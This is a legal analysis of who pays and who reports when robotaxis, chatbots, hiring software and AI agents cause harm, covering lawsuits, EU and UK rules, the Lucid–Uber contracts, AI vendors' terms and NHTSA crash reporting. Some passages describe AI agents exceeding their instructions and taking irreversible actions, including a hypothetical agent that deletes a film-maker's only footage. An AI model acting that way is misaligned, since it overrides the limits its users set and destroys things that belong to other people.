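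The United States (2025), in its court answer to the families' master complaint, agreed that American Airlines Group owns both American and PSA, and that PSA flies for American under the American Eagle brand. Ownership alone does not normally make one company liable for another's mistakes, and American does not own PSA. To hold American liable, the families need to show that PSA acted as American's agent, that American owed its ticket-holders a carrier's duty, or that American was itself careless.

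The first lawsuit, *Complaint* (Crafton, 2025), named American, PSA and the US government as defendants. In the master complaint, which sets out their common case, the families ask the court to hold all three jointly and severally liable. They allege that the jet's crew failed to act on an alert from their collision-avoidance equipment about 19 seconds before impact. They also allege that the airlines did not train crews to judge a late request to switch to a shorter runway, did not tell them about the nearby helicopter routes, and manipulated the airport's arrival-rate system to fit in more flights per hour.

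The accusation about arrivals matters most for a marketing carrier. If a court accepted it against American, American would be liable for its own scheduling decisions, regardless of who had operational control of the flight. However, the complaint makes these accusations against "the Airline Defendants" as a group, so the families would still have to show which airline did what.

In a court filing on 17 December 2025, the government admitted that it was liable "among other tortfeasors", meaning others whose wrongs contributed to the harm. It conceded that the helicopter's pilots had failed to see and avoid the jet and that an air traffic controller had broken an FAA rule. It also said that the jet's pilots had failed to keep a proper watch. The filing therefore helps the families, but it also seeks to make the airlines pay part of the compensation. The government did not concede that it could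 be required to pay for the whole loss.

American and PSA both asked the court to dismiss the claims against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River*. American filed its motion on the day the government admitted liability, arguing that the families could not show it had violated any federal standard, Legal Newsline reported. *American Airlines, PSA Eye Exit In DCA Midair Collision Suits* (Chiem, 2026) reported that American also argued the families should mainly pursue the government. Judge Ana Reyes scheduled a hearing on the motions for 27 February 2026. She had already set a trial for April 2027, according to The Independent's *Trial date set for deadliest US air disaster*.

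The accident investigation partly supports American's argument. *US senators criticize FAA for failures before helicopter collision* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the NTSB attributed the collision to the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport. But the NTSB identifies causes to prevent future accidents and does not decide who pays. An airline can still be partly liable for a collision that the regulator made likely.

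The argument about federal standards would have larger consequences if courts accepted it. If meeting the federal minimum is enough, Colgan would not have been negligent in leaving out stall-recovery training. The families also have practical reasons to keep the airlines in the case, because a judge decides claims against the US government without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

### The argument that Uber only matches people

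When a driver hurts someone, Uber usually argues that it is not a carrier, because it only matches riders with independent suppliers of transport and a company that only matches people does not carry anyone. This argument does not show that Uber owes nothing, since it might be liable on another ground.

An arbitrator rejected this defence in a decision that became public in September 2026. In 2023, Emily Normandin-Parker, 23, ordered an Uber in Orange County, California, to take her and a friend home after an evening of drinking. The friend vomited, and the driver, Vu Tran, pulled over in a gore point, the wedge of road between a motorway and its ramp. All three got out. Tran argued with the friend, and neither of them saw traffic hit and kill Normandin-Parker. Tran left the scene, stopped at the next exit and called Uber about a cleaning fee.

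The arbitrator, Richard Stone, a retired judge, found that Tran had put the two women in danger by stopping there in anger and then abandoning them. He held Uber vicariously liable for Tran's negligence and made Uber and Tran jointly responsible for paying $20 million to each parent. Stone issued the decision in July, and the parents' lawyers released it two months later. Uber said Stone was wrong to hold it legally responsible.

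The premise that Uber only matches people is a weak description of its business. Unlike a noticeboard, Uber chooses which driver to offer, calculates the fare, takes the payment and can remove a driver from the app. Tran's call about the cleaning fee also suggests that he expected Uber to deal with the passenger's money.

Uber has a better case that its drivers are independent. Proposition 22, a measure that California's voters approved in 2020, lets ride-hailing companies treat drivers as contractors if, among other conditions, the drivers choose their own hours and can turn down rides. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Ordered to Pay $40 Million to Parents of Woman Killed*, described the case as a test of the measure's limits. Stone did not accept that a driver's status as a contractor freed Uber from liability. That seems right, because a contractor can still be a company's agent, and whether someone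 earns overtime is a separate question from whether a company is liable to a stranger for that person's mistakes.

Whether a platform is liable as a carrier should depend on whether it promised the ride. A travel agent who simply books a coach trip does not become a coach company. Under the Montreal Convention, however, a contracting carrier is liable even if it flies no part of the journey, because it promised the journey in its own name. Uber's terms deny that it provides transport, but a passenger orders from Uber, pays Uber and has little say over who turns up. A court could reasonably decide that this amounts to a promise from Uber.

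One award is weak evidence of how courts will rule. It sets no precedent, and Stone noted that no witness had been entirely credible. Still, its legal basis could matter outside arbitration. A carrier's duty protects only passengers, while a company that is vicariously liable for a driver may also have to pay a cyclist the driver hits.

### When the driver is another company's software

Some of this reasoning changes when a Waymo replaces a human driver. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be negligent. To hold Uber liable for Waymo's conduct, the claimant has to show that Waymo was at fault, for example in how it tested the software, and that either Waymo acted as Uber's agent or Uber owed the passenger a duty it could not delegate. A claimant who alleges a defect can sue Waymo directly.

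Uber's claim of independence is more convincing with Waymo than with human drivers, because Waymo is a large company that sells rides through its own app in other cities, and Uber cannot retrain or rewrite its software. Proposition 22 does not apply, since it concerns human drivers. But Uber's claim that it only matches people is weaker, at least in Austin, where Uber dispatches the fleet and hired Avomo to look after it. An injured person there could argue that Uber itself was negligent without having to prove that it was a carrier.

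Suppose a passenger who booked a Waymo through Uber is sick and asks to stop, and the car pulls into a gore point, the wedge of road between a motorway and its slip road. The passenger gets out and another car hits them. Waymo's software chose the place, so Waymo is the obvious defendant in negligence or product liability. The software may also not notice when a passenger is too drunk to stand beside a motorway. If Uber's support staff had advised the passenger by phone to get out, Uber might be negligent too. And if a court treated Uber as the carrier, the passenger could sue Uber without first proving which company had made the mistake.

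### Britain's insurers pay first

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to compensate the injured person directly when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The claimant has to show only that the vehicle caused the accident at least in part, not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

The insurer can then recover its money from any company that would have been liable to the injured person under ordinary law. For example, a robotaxi in London might hit a cyclist while changing lanes, and the fleet company's insurer might pay the cyclist £300,000. If the insurer believes the driving software was at fault, it can sue the autonomy vendor. It will need to prove negligence or a defect, as the cyclist would have had to, but it has lawyers and engineers and can compare the crash with other claims.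 If it cannot prove either, it bears the loss and the cyclist keeps the money.

Passengers and bystanders have nearly the same rights under this rule. Insurers can't use the policy's terms to avoid paying an injured person whom the policy doesn't insure. They may exclude claims by an insured person who altered the software in breach of the policy, or who failed to install an update they should have known was safety-critical. A claimant whose own carelessness contributed to the accident receives less.

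The insurer's chances of recovering the money are less certain. Britain's main statute on defective products, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, does not clearly cover software supplied separately from physical goods. An insurer may therefore have an easier claim against the company that built the whole car than against the one that wrote the code, even when the code caused the injury.

The rule also applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving, and authorisation under the 2024 Act has not yet begun. Passengers on London's first pilot services may therefore have to rely on negligence claims and the vehicle's ordinary insurance.

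### Software under the EU's new product rules

The EU has chosen to make product liability itself easier to use. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive it replaces dates from 1985 and does not mention software. The new one expressly treats software as a product, whether someone installs it on a device or uses it over the internet. (Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.)

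An injured person can claim against the manufacturers of the finished product and of a defective component. In Madrid, that could mean the vehicle maker and WeRide, whose software is a component of the car. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as WeRide is, the claimant can also pursue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the cyclist who lost $200,000 under the Texas rule would not lose it in Madrid. The companies cannot exclude their liability to the injured person by contract.

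The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, such as a robotaxi driving into a parked bus on a clear day. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect was likely.

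Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect appeared after they put the product on the market, but not if it comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control. This exception fits robotaxis because vendors keep changing the software after the cars are on the road. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a court judging whether a product was defective must also consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A vendor could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence.

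The operator and the platform mostly fall outside these rules. Cleaning a sensor is not manufacturing, so someone hurt because Avomo did it badly would need a negligence claim or the car's insurance. Some online marketplaces can be liable for goods they appear to sell themselves, but Uber sells rides, which are a service. The cars on test in Madrid since September may also count as having entered service before these rules start to apply, in which case the 1985 rules could govern a crash in 2027.

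### Chatbots and hiring software

The best-known rulings on AI systems that do not control vehicles or other heavy machines concern money and jobs. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. The chatbot's answer indicated that a passenger could claim the discount after buying a full-price ticket, but the airline's policy, given on another page of the site, did not allow this. When Air Canada refused a refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

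In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website and double-check another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

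The ruling held the operator liable, which was the business that offered the chatbot to its customers. The chatbot's developer was not a party to the case. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to reject, because if neither the chatbot nor the business can be held liable, the customer has nobody to claim from.

In *Mobley v Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, the defendant is one step further up the supply chain. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and received no offer. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. Workday argued that it only supplied software.

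In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed. American employment discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Mobley alleged that the employers had handed Workday part of the job of rejecting applicants. He received one rejection in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. The judge distinguished Workday's software from ordinary office software such as a spreadsheet, which doesn't make such decisions for the employer. In May 2025, she provisionally let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

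Workday sells a finished system, so under *Mobley* the company that built the tool can face liability, and the employers may also be liable. But this route depends on the wording of discrimination law, so it would not automatically help someone whom an AI agent injured or defrauded. Neither case reached a separate model developer or a cloud company that hosts a model.

Under the EU's new directive, a model developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a component, but only for some kinds of harm. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not have helped Moffatt or Mobley. In the earlier example of a shop's customer-service agent, a customer might have a claim if the agent deleted their family photographs. The shop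 could not recover refunds that the agent paid by mistake under the directive, because only individuals can claim.

### An agent that does something nobody expected

One way AI agents make negligence claims harder is that a business can say it could not have foreseen what its agent would do. Blycha and colleagues argue that this defence should usually fail, because negligence law requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. Agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so a business that deploys one should expect trouble of that kind and accepts unpredictability as part of the risk.

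This is a good answer to a business that connects an agent to its payment system and then says it did not expect money to go missing. But the injured person still has to identify a reasonable precaution that the business neglected, such as a spending limit or a human check on large payments. If the business took every reasonable precaution, the victim bears the loss under negligence law.

Strict liability for whoever deploys an agent would close that gap, but Blycha and colleagues describe it as an open legal question. They worry that businesses with no practical way to manage or insure the risk would avoid agents. They propose their own system for registering agents and tying each one to a legally responsible person. Their concern about tracing responsibility is reasonable whether or not that system is adopted, since existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act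 but not which company is legally responsible for the result.

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues still relied on *Moffatt* and the 2024 ruling in *Mobley* as authority on a deployer's responsibility. In a newer case against a developer, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Because the suit concerns the developer's own conduct, even a victory for California might not settle who pays when a business deploys someone else's agent and the agent harms a customer.

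## How the companies divide losses and duties by contract

When a court orders one company to pay an injured person, that company will often try to recover the money from its partners. Whether it succeeds depends largely on the contracts they signed before the accident.

Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian and a court orders Uber to pay her $25 million. The carmaker may have given Uber an indemnity, a promise to cover Uber's losses from a stated kind of claim. It usually includes a duty to defend, which means hiring and paying Uber's lawyers. But the contract may cap what the carmaker can owe Uber, say at $10 million. If the cap applies to the indemnity, Uber bears the other $15 million itself. Otherwise, it recovers the full $25 million.

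Warranties and insurance clauses also matter. A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product, and the usual remedy for breaking it is a repair or a replacement part. An insurance clause requires a company to buy a specified type and amount of insurance, so that the insurer can pay at least part of what the company owes if it runs short of cash.

The pedestrian is entitled to $25 million from Uber in every version of this example. She never agreed to the cap, so it can't reduce her claim. She also normally can't enforce the indemnity. Courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract made for the outsider's benefit, but companies usually add a clause to rule this out. The contracts still affect her indirectly, because they influence which company has a reason to spend money on preventing accidents and whether the company she sues has insurance.

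### The contract between Lucid and Uber

Robotaxi companies rarely publish their contracts, but Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, includes the Vehicle Production Agreement that Lucid and Uber signed on 16 July 2025. Uber and the fleet operators it chooses must buy at least 20,000 modified Lucid Gravity cars over six years, provided Lucid meets certain conditions. Uber also agreed to buy $300 million of Lucid's shares.

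The companies blacked out much of the text. Securities rules allow this for terms that a company keeps confidential and considers "not material". Materiality here means importance to investors, so the hidden terms could still include who has to tell whom about a faulty brake.

Nuro, which supplies the driving software, is not a party to the agreement. Lucid accepts responsibility for its subcontractors' failures as if they were its own, but under the agreement's definitions Nuro is not a subcontractor. The section on subcontractors has a clause headed "ADS Provider", meaning Nuro, but the companies blacked out its entire text.

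A contract between two companies cannot impose duties on a third, so Uber made Lucid sign a separate "Integration Agreement" with Nuro. Under that agreement, Nuro must carry insurance and indemnify Lucid against claims arising from what the driving system does or fails to do. Nuro must also fix faults that the system causes and give Lucid the information it needs for regulators.

Lucid gives Nuro a way to send software updates to the cars, but it does not test or install them and accepts no liability for their effects. Nuro alone must show that the cars meet the rules on autonomous operation. Nuro also writes the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Lucid must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to supply the information Nuro needs for the safety case.

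This division is sensible when a fault clearly belongs to the car or to the software. But suppose the software asks for hard braking and the car's brake controller responds a fraction of a second too late, although each works properly when tested alone. The contract calls this an "Interoperability Issue", which is a failure in how the car and the software work together. It must not be solely the software's fault, and it must disappear when engineers remove the software. Lucid must help find the cause, and responsibility for correcting the problem then depends on "the Parties' relative fault".

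The contract is between Lucid and Uber, but Uber designed neither the brakes nor the software. If Nuro was mostly at fault, the unredacted text does not explain how its share affects the calculation. Uber may have a separate contract with Nuro that covers this. The insurance section refers to another two-party agreement, but the companies redacted the names.

### Permits and reports to the authorities

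Section 6.2 requires Lucid to obtain the permits needed to build and sell the cars and for a human to drive them on public roads. "Uber and/or the ADS Provider" must obtain those needed for driverless operation.

That "and/or" leaves open whether Nuro or Uber must obtain a given permit. A robotaxi service may need one permit for the driverless car and another for carrying passengers, as in California, so Nuro could obtain the first and Uber the second. But if a permit lapsed because each thought the other was renewing it, this clause would establish only that Lucid was not at fault, without settling which of the other two was.

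Under section 6.7, Lucid files the legally required reports on the cars, including defect reports. When Lucid asks in writing for information it reasonably needs, Uber must supply it within a commercially reasonable time. But Lucid might not know what to ask for. For example, Uber's fleet operators might notice that a door latch sticks after 60,000 miles, long before any private owner has driven that far. A separate duty in the contract to share safety problems covers such cases.

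### Safety problems and recalls

Section 11.1 requires Lucid and Uber to tell each other promptly about any potential safety defect they learn of, without waiting to be certain or to be asked. Uber would have to tell Lucid about the door latch once it learned that the latch might be defective.

Nuro's corresponding duty is less clear. The clause provides for Nuro to tell both companies promptly about problems it learns of, but Lucid and Uber redacted the words just before this, which probably identify who must get Nuro to make the reports. These reports may be the most important flow of safety information in the arrangement, because Nuro's engineers see how the software behaves on the road.

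Once a problem is known, section 11.4 gives Lucid, not Uber, the authority to decide whether to recall the cars. Uber must cooperate, and if a regulator asks it about the cars, it must pass the inquiry to Lucid.

There is a good argument for giving one company the decision. Federal law already requires manufacturers to recall defective vehicles, and a committee of two companies could argue for weeks while the cars stayed on the road. The agreement sets up such a committee for other business, which meets monthly and must be unanimous on anything it has the power to decide.

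Lucid both decides on a recall and pays for the repairs, so it has a financial reason to delay one. Uber has less power, but it can stop sending passengers to the cars. The clause binds only Lucid and Uber, so a regulator can still order a recall that Lucid does not want, and Nuro keeps any duty it has under federal law to recall its own software. If the fault is in that software, Lucid could announce a recall but could not write the fix itself.

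### Who pays when somebody is hurt

Section 12.1 deals with claims by outsiders for death, injury or property damage. In the visible text, Lucid promises to indemnify Uber against any such claim, with listed exceptions, while Uber promises to indemnify Lucid only for claims that arise from two listed causes. Lucid therefore seems to take on more, but how much more depends on the exceptions, and the companies blacked out nearly all of them.

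One exception is partly readable and concerns breaches of the law, including the permit rules for robotaxi services. Another may well concern Nuro's software, but this is only a guess, based on Lucid's refusal to take responsibility for software updates and its own indemnity from Nuro.

If the guess is right, Uber could pay the pedestrian her $25 million and then try to recover it from Lucid. If Lucid replied that the software was to blame, Uber would have to rely on whatever Nuro promised it in another contract. If the pedestrian sued Lucid instead, Lucid could try to recover the money from Nuro under the Integration Agreement. Each company's position depends on a different document, and the pedestrian can read only part of one of them.

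Many claims will be what the contract calls "Joint Claims", where the allegations or evidence do not show that only one company's indemnity applies. These may be the most common kind, because an injured person, like the families suing over flight 5342, rarely knows at the start which company made the mistake. Lucid and Uber must consult and keep each other informed about Joint Claims, but they redacted the terms on how to choose which company leads the defence and how they share the costs.

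Section 12.4 caps what either company can owe the other, but this cap is just as hard to assess because the public version leaves out the amount and most of the exceptions. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the indemnities for injury count towards the cap, which made a difference of $15 million in the earlier example.

If Lucid and Uber cannot agree on which of them finally pays, a single arbitrator in San Francisco decides, and both companies must keep the case confidential. Their dispute may therefore never become public, even if a pedestrian's lawsuit establishes in open court that the robotaxi was at fault.

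### Warranties and insurance

Lucid's standard warranty covers most of the car for four years or 50,000 miles, whichever comes first, and the battery for eight years or 100,000 miles. A robotaxi driving 150 miles a day would pass 50,000 miles in about 11 months. Lucid and Uber wrote special warranty terms for the robotaxis but redacted them too.

The standard warranty obliges Lucid to repair, replace or adjust faulty parts. It excludes knock-on losses such as lost income. It also gives no rights to anyone injured by a faulty part, who would have to rely on product liability or negligence law instead.

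Lucid must carry product liability insurance that expressly includes cars used for ride-hailing. Uber must ensure that either it or its fleet operators carry commercial motor insurance for the same use. A depot company that had no part in negotiating the contract may therefore have to buy a policy. The required amounts of cover are secret. A company's policy limit does not cap what it owes under an indemnity, so a company with too little insurance must pay the rest itself.

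A carmaker that relies on its investors may be unable to pay an indemnity. Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) disclosed that in April 2026 the company arranged to raise $550 million from an affiliate of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and $200 million from Uber. An uninsured indemnity from such a company is worth less if its investors stop providing money.

Under section 21.5, the agreement is not meant to benefit anyone outside it unless a clause specifically states otherwise. The pedestrian therefore could not sue Uber for failing to buy the insurance it had promised Lucid.

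| Subject | What the public can read | What the companies blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro's safety reports | Lucid and Uber should both receive them promptly | Who must make sure that this happens |
| Injury claims | Each company indemnifies the other for some of them | Nearly all the conditions |
| Joint Claims | The companies must consult each other | Who leads the defence and how they share the costs |
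| Liability cap | The contract limits what each can owe the other | The amount and most of the exceptions |
| Insurance | The kinds of policy each side must arrange | The amounts |
| Data sharing | Section 15.7 and an exhibit deal with it | Everything else |

The missing terms on data may matter most for safety. Everything in Section 15.7 after the words "As between the Parties" is blacked out, and the exhibit on data sharing is blank apart from its title. The public cannot know whether Lucid receives the driving records that might reveal a slowly failing part or has to ask for them.

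### The 2026 agreement

On 14 April 2026, Lucid and Uber signed another agreement, for at least 25,000 vehicles of a smaller Lucid model. Production should start in late 2028, again with Nuro's software. Much of the wording is the same, but several changes affect who is responsible for what.

The companies blacked out their own names in the section on permits, so a reader cannot tell which company is "solely responsible" for some permits or "primarily responsible" for others. According to Lucid's summary at the front of the filing, Uber's commitment for cars bought outside the US depends partly on Lucid's ability to obtain and keep the necessary permits. Lucid may therefore have taken on a larger share of this work abroad.

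The new version also gives Lucid more duties for the finished robotaxi. In 2025 Lucid promised to supply the labels and documents legally required to sell the car. The new version adds those required to operate it with Nuro's software installed. Lucid must keep test records for this complete vehicle and file reports on it where a country requires them. This is an improvement, because a regulator investigating a crash needs to know how the complete vehicle behaves.

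The 2026 text still requires Lucid to sign an integration agreement with Nuro, but it no longer specifies that Lucid must obtain Nuro's promises to carry insurance, indemnify Lucid and promptly fix its own faults. The most likely explanation is that those promises now appear in a contract between the two companies, since they had been working together for nearly a year. But the public can no longer confirm that the promises exist.

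### What riders agree to

Unlike a pedestrian, a passenger has accepted the platform's terms. In its *U.S. Terms of Use*, Uber states that it is not a common carrier and that other companies operate the robotaxis. Riders acknowledge that the cars rely on "emerging technologies" and may behave erratically with little or no warning. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, still recorded this clause in July 2026.

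Uber also excludes liability for injury and death, even where its own negligence caused the harm. Another clause requires riders to indemnify Uber against claims arising from their use of the service. Read literally, this clause might require a passenger whose robotaxi hit a cyclist to reimburse Uber for the cyclist's claim. A court would probably refuse to enforce it against someone who was only a passenger.

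These exclusions are weaker than they look, because Uber accepts that they do not remove rights the law protects. In California, for instance, a common carrier cannot use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, which gives Uber a strong reason to deny that it is one. The same denial failed in the Normandin-Parker arbitration.

Uber extends its arbitration clause to a friend who rides on someone else's booking. The company makes the person who booked responsible for giving the friend the terms, but a friend who never saw them may still object.

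Uber promises riders no insurance beyond what the law requires, and it reserves the right to reduce or cancel its cover without telling them. It makes a firmer promise to Lucid, which is to make sure that somebody has insured the cars for ride-hailing. Only Lucid can enforce that promise, although riders have more to lose if the cover lapses.

Autonomy vendors may ask riders to agree to additional terms. Motional, which develops driverless cars, published a waiver for people who book its cars through Uber. Under the waiver, anyone who gets in accepts the risks of riding in a moving vehicle and acknowledges that Motional is an independent contractor "providing transportation services" and not Uber's agent.

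This wording makes it harder to hold Uber vicariously liable for Motional's mistakes. But a company that describes itself as providing transport will also find it harder to deny being a carrier.

Uber's updated guidelines for autonomy companies set out how it expects them to show that their vehicles are safe. A lawyer for an injured passenger could use such guidelines as evidence that Uber controls its partners. Uber tries to block this argument in its terms, which provide that nothing it does for safety makes a partner its agent. The clause is self-serving, but the concern behind it is reasonable, because platforms would have a reason to check less if every safety check made them more liable.

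### What AI companies promise their customers

Lucid's indemnity covers claims for death, injury and damaged property, with exceptions. The standard indemnity from AI companies is much narrower, mainly covering claims that the model or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property.

This pattern appears in Anthropic's commercial terms and Amazon Web Services' customer agreement, both as they stood in 2025, and in OpenAI's business terms of November 2023. The companies revise their terms often, so the current wording may differ. Anthropic and OpenAI develop models, while Amazon also hosts other developers' models on its cloud. Amazon's copyright promise covers only listed AI services of its own, so a customer who uses another developer's model through Amazon has to look for protection in that developer's terms.

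Copyright is the risk that customers are least able to manage, because the developer chose the training data and a business using the model can't check it. Developers see accidents as different because the customer decides what the agent can access. They are partly right, since a customer can refuse to let an agent delete files, but it can't find out how often the model misreads an instruction to tidy a folder.

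Each company also has a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud and attacks on computer systems. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 also prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as credit, employment and medicine unless a human reviews them. A customer that breaks these rules can lose its copyright protection and may have to indemnify the developer.

The terms differ most in which claims the customer must indemnify. Under Anthropic's terms, customers cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that break the rules. OpenAI's 2023 terms also made customers cover claims related to any application they had built with the model, even if they had broken no rule. Amazon's terms are broader still and make customers cover claims arising from their use of its services.

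All three companies cap their ordinary liability at about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude many indirect losses and make few promises about how well the service will work.

### An agent that deletes the wrong files

Suppose a marketing agency builds an agent on a developer's model and asks it to clear old files from a shared folder. The agent deletes the only copy of a freelance film-maker's footage, which one of the agency's clients had put in the folder. Reshooting it would cost $300,000, and the agency has paid the developer $20,000 over the past year.

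The film-maker has no contract with the agency or the developer, so no cap applies to his claim. He can sue the agency for negligence because it let an agent delete files without a backup or a human check. His main difficulty is that courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. If it does not, a court may treat the loss as purely financial, which is much harder to recover in negligence. The EU's new product liability rules would not help him because they exclude data used for work.

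If he wins, the agency will want the developer to contribute. The copyright indemnity does not apply, even though the footage is protected by copyright, because his complaint is that the agent destroyed it, not that anyone copied it. The agency could claim that the developer broke their contract, but the developer promised little about how the model would perform, and its terms exclude many losses of data. Even if that claim succeeded, the cap would limit the agency's recovery to about $20,000.

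The film-maker could sue the developer instead. He would have to prove that the developer was careless or that its model was defective, but the cap would not limit his claim. If he won, the developer could seek reimbursement from the agency. Under OpenAI's 2023 wording, the agency would probably have to reimburse all $300,000, because the claim relates to an application it built and the cap did not apply to indemnities. Under Anthropic's 2025 wording, the agency would owe this only if the claim concerned data it had supplied or if it had broken the usage rules.

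If the agency had used the model through Amazon's cloud and the film-maker sued Amazon as well, Amazon could also ask the agency to cover its losses. In most of these cases, the agency or its insurer would pay nearly all of the losses.

The cap is defensible for a single accident, because the agency gave the agent permission to delete files and a developer that earns $20,000 a year from a customer cannot insure everything the customer owns. It is harder to defend if the same fault in the model destroys files at 500 agencies. The losses would total $150 million, but the caps would limit the developer's liability to the agencies to about $10 million, even though only the developer can correct the model.

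## Who must report an incident

Two companies can privately settle which of them pays for an accident, but the law requires some incidents to be reported to a public authority. Someone has to notice that something happened, recognise it as an event the law covers, and tell the authority. In a company that builds, runs and sells its own service, one safety department can do all three. When three companies share the work, a different company can handle each step.

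For example, a Waymo in Austin brakes sharply for a plastic bag. The driver behind swerves and knocks down a cyclist. Nothing touches the Waymo and it drives on, but its passenger sees the crash through the rear window and mentions it to Uber's support staff. Uber has now noticed the event. To recognise it as reportable, someone has to know that US rules cover a crash that a robotaxi contributed to by braking, and that the driving system was on at the time. Waymo can confirm the second point from its records, and it is also the company that has to tell the authority. If Uber's support staff file the message as a complaint about a jerky ride, and the car's sensors missed the collision behind it, Waymo may never know that it has a crash to report.

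### The US crash-reporting order

The authority in this example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Its crash-reporting rules are in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA confirmed in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order unchanged, although it plans to make it a permanent regulation.

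The order covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was on at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. It also covers some driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, under narrower rules. The reporting deadline depends on how serious the crash was.

| What happened | When the report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opened, or a vehicle needed towing | Within five calendar days of the company receiving notice |
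| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the following month |
| Less damage than that, but the robotaxi hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the following month |
| The robotaxi passed a stopped school bus and hit nothing | No crash report |

The Austin cyclist's crash belongs in the first row, even though another car hit the cyclist. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

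Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA relaxed the deadline because it forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* added that most companies contact the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. This is a reasonable defence of the change, but it depends on companies choosing to report the worst crashes early.

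The order makes the second step, recognition, easier. A company has "notice" of a crash once it receives information about it from any source, including a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper, even if it hasn't verified that information. Waymo couldn't delay the five-day count until its engineers finished an investigation.

But the reporting period starts when a company covered by the order receives the information. If Uber takes three weeks to forward the passenger's message to Waymo, Waymo can report the crash four days after that and still be on time.

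### Whether a ride-hailing app has to report

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA has named and served with it, 106 of them in 2026. They include Waymo, Jaguar Land Rover, Tesla, Lucid and Nuro, but not Uber, Lyft, Avomo or Moove. The 108 companies that received the original order included "rideshare" firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

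NHTSA could name Uber in the order without first proving that it was a manufacturer or an operator, because the underlying statute lets the agency require "any person" to file reports. The order defines an operator as the entity "operating" a vehicle with an automated driving system on a public road, which leaves unclear whether dispatching the car counts. It does cover some companies that mainly run vehicles for others, such as the bus contractors Transdev and MV Transportation. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA explained that it had not built the requirements around particular uses such as "commercial ride-hailing" and that doing so would require a larger overhaul.

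Waymo has the driving records and can write a far better report than Uber, which is the argument for not making Uber file one. But Uber may be the first to hear from a passenger. Requiring a platform to pass any account of a collision to the vendor within a day would deal with this, and is a much smaller duty than filing a report. Some contracts already require part of this (Lucid and Uber must tell each other about potential defects, for instance), but NHTSA can't fine anyone for breaking a private contract.

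### Several companies, one crash

Under earlier versions of the order, NHTSA often received several reports of the same crash, because the vendor, the operator and the vehicle maker each had to file one. The agency found that the duplicates added little and that staff sometimes mistook an already reported crash for a new one. Now one report is enough, unless another company has "materially different information". Each company on the list must still either report the crash or make sure that another suitable company on the list has done so.

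This rule is better than letting the companies choose who reports. If Waymo and Jaguar each assume the other has filed, both are in breach.

The exception for different information is harder to apply. Suppose Waymo reports a crash and Jaguar has a record showing that the brakes responded slowly. Jaguar has to file its own report if Waymo's left this out. But a filing company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of its written account confidential, and the public version then omits them. Jaguar may have to ask Waymo what it wrote, and Waymo may not want to tell a company it might soon sue.

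The order also has a gap in what counts as an incident. When Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, the company didn't have to file a crash report unless a car hit something. Commenters proposed a range of additions to the order in 2026, and NHTSA responded that reporting near misses would increase the burden on companies and that manufacturers must still report safety defects, whether or not there has been a crash. That duty eventually led to a recall of Waymo's software. But a company has to report a defect only once it has concluded that there is one. A rule on near misses would have given NHTSA the individual cases while Waymo was still deciding whether there was a defect.

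### What the reports led to at Avride

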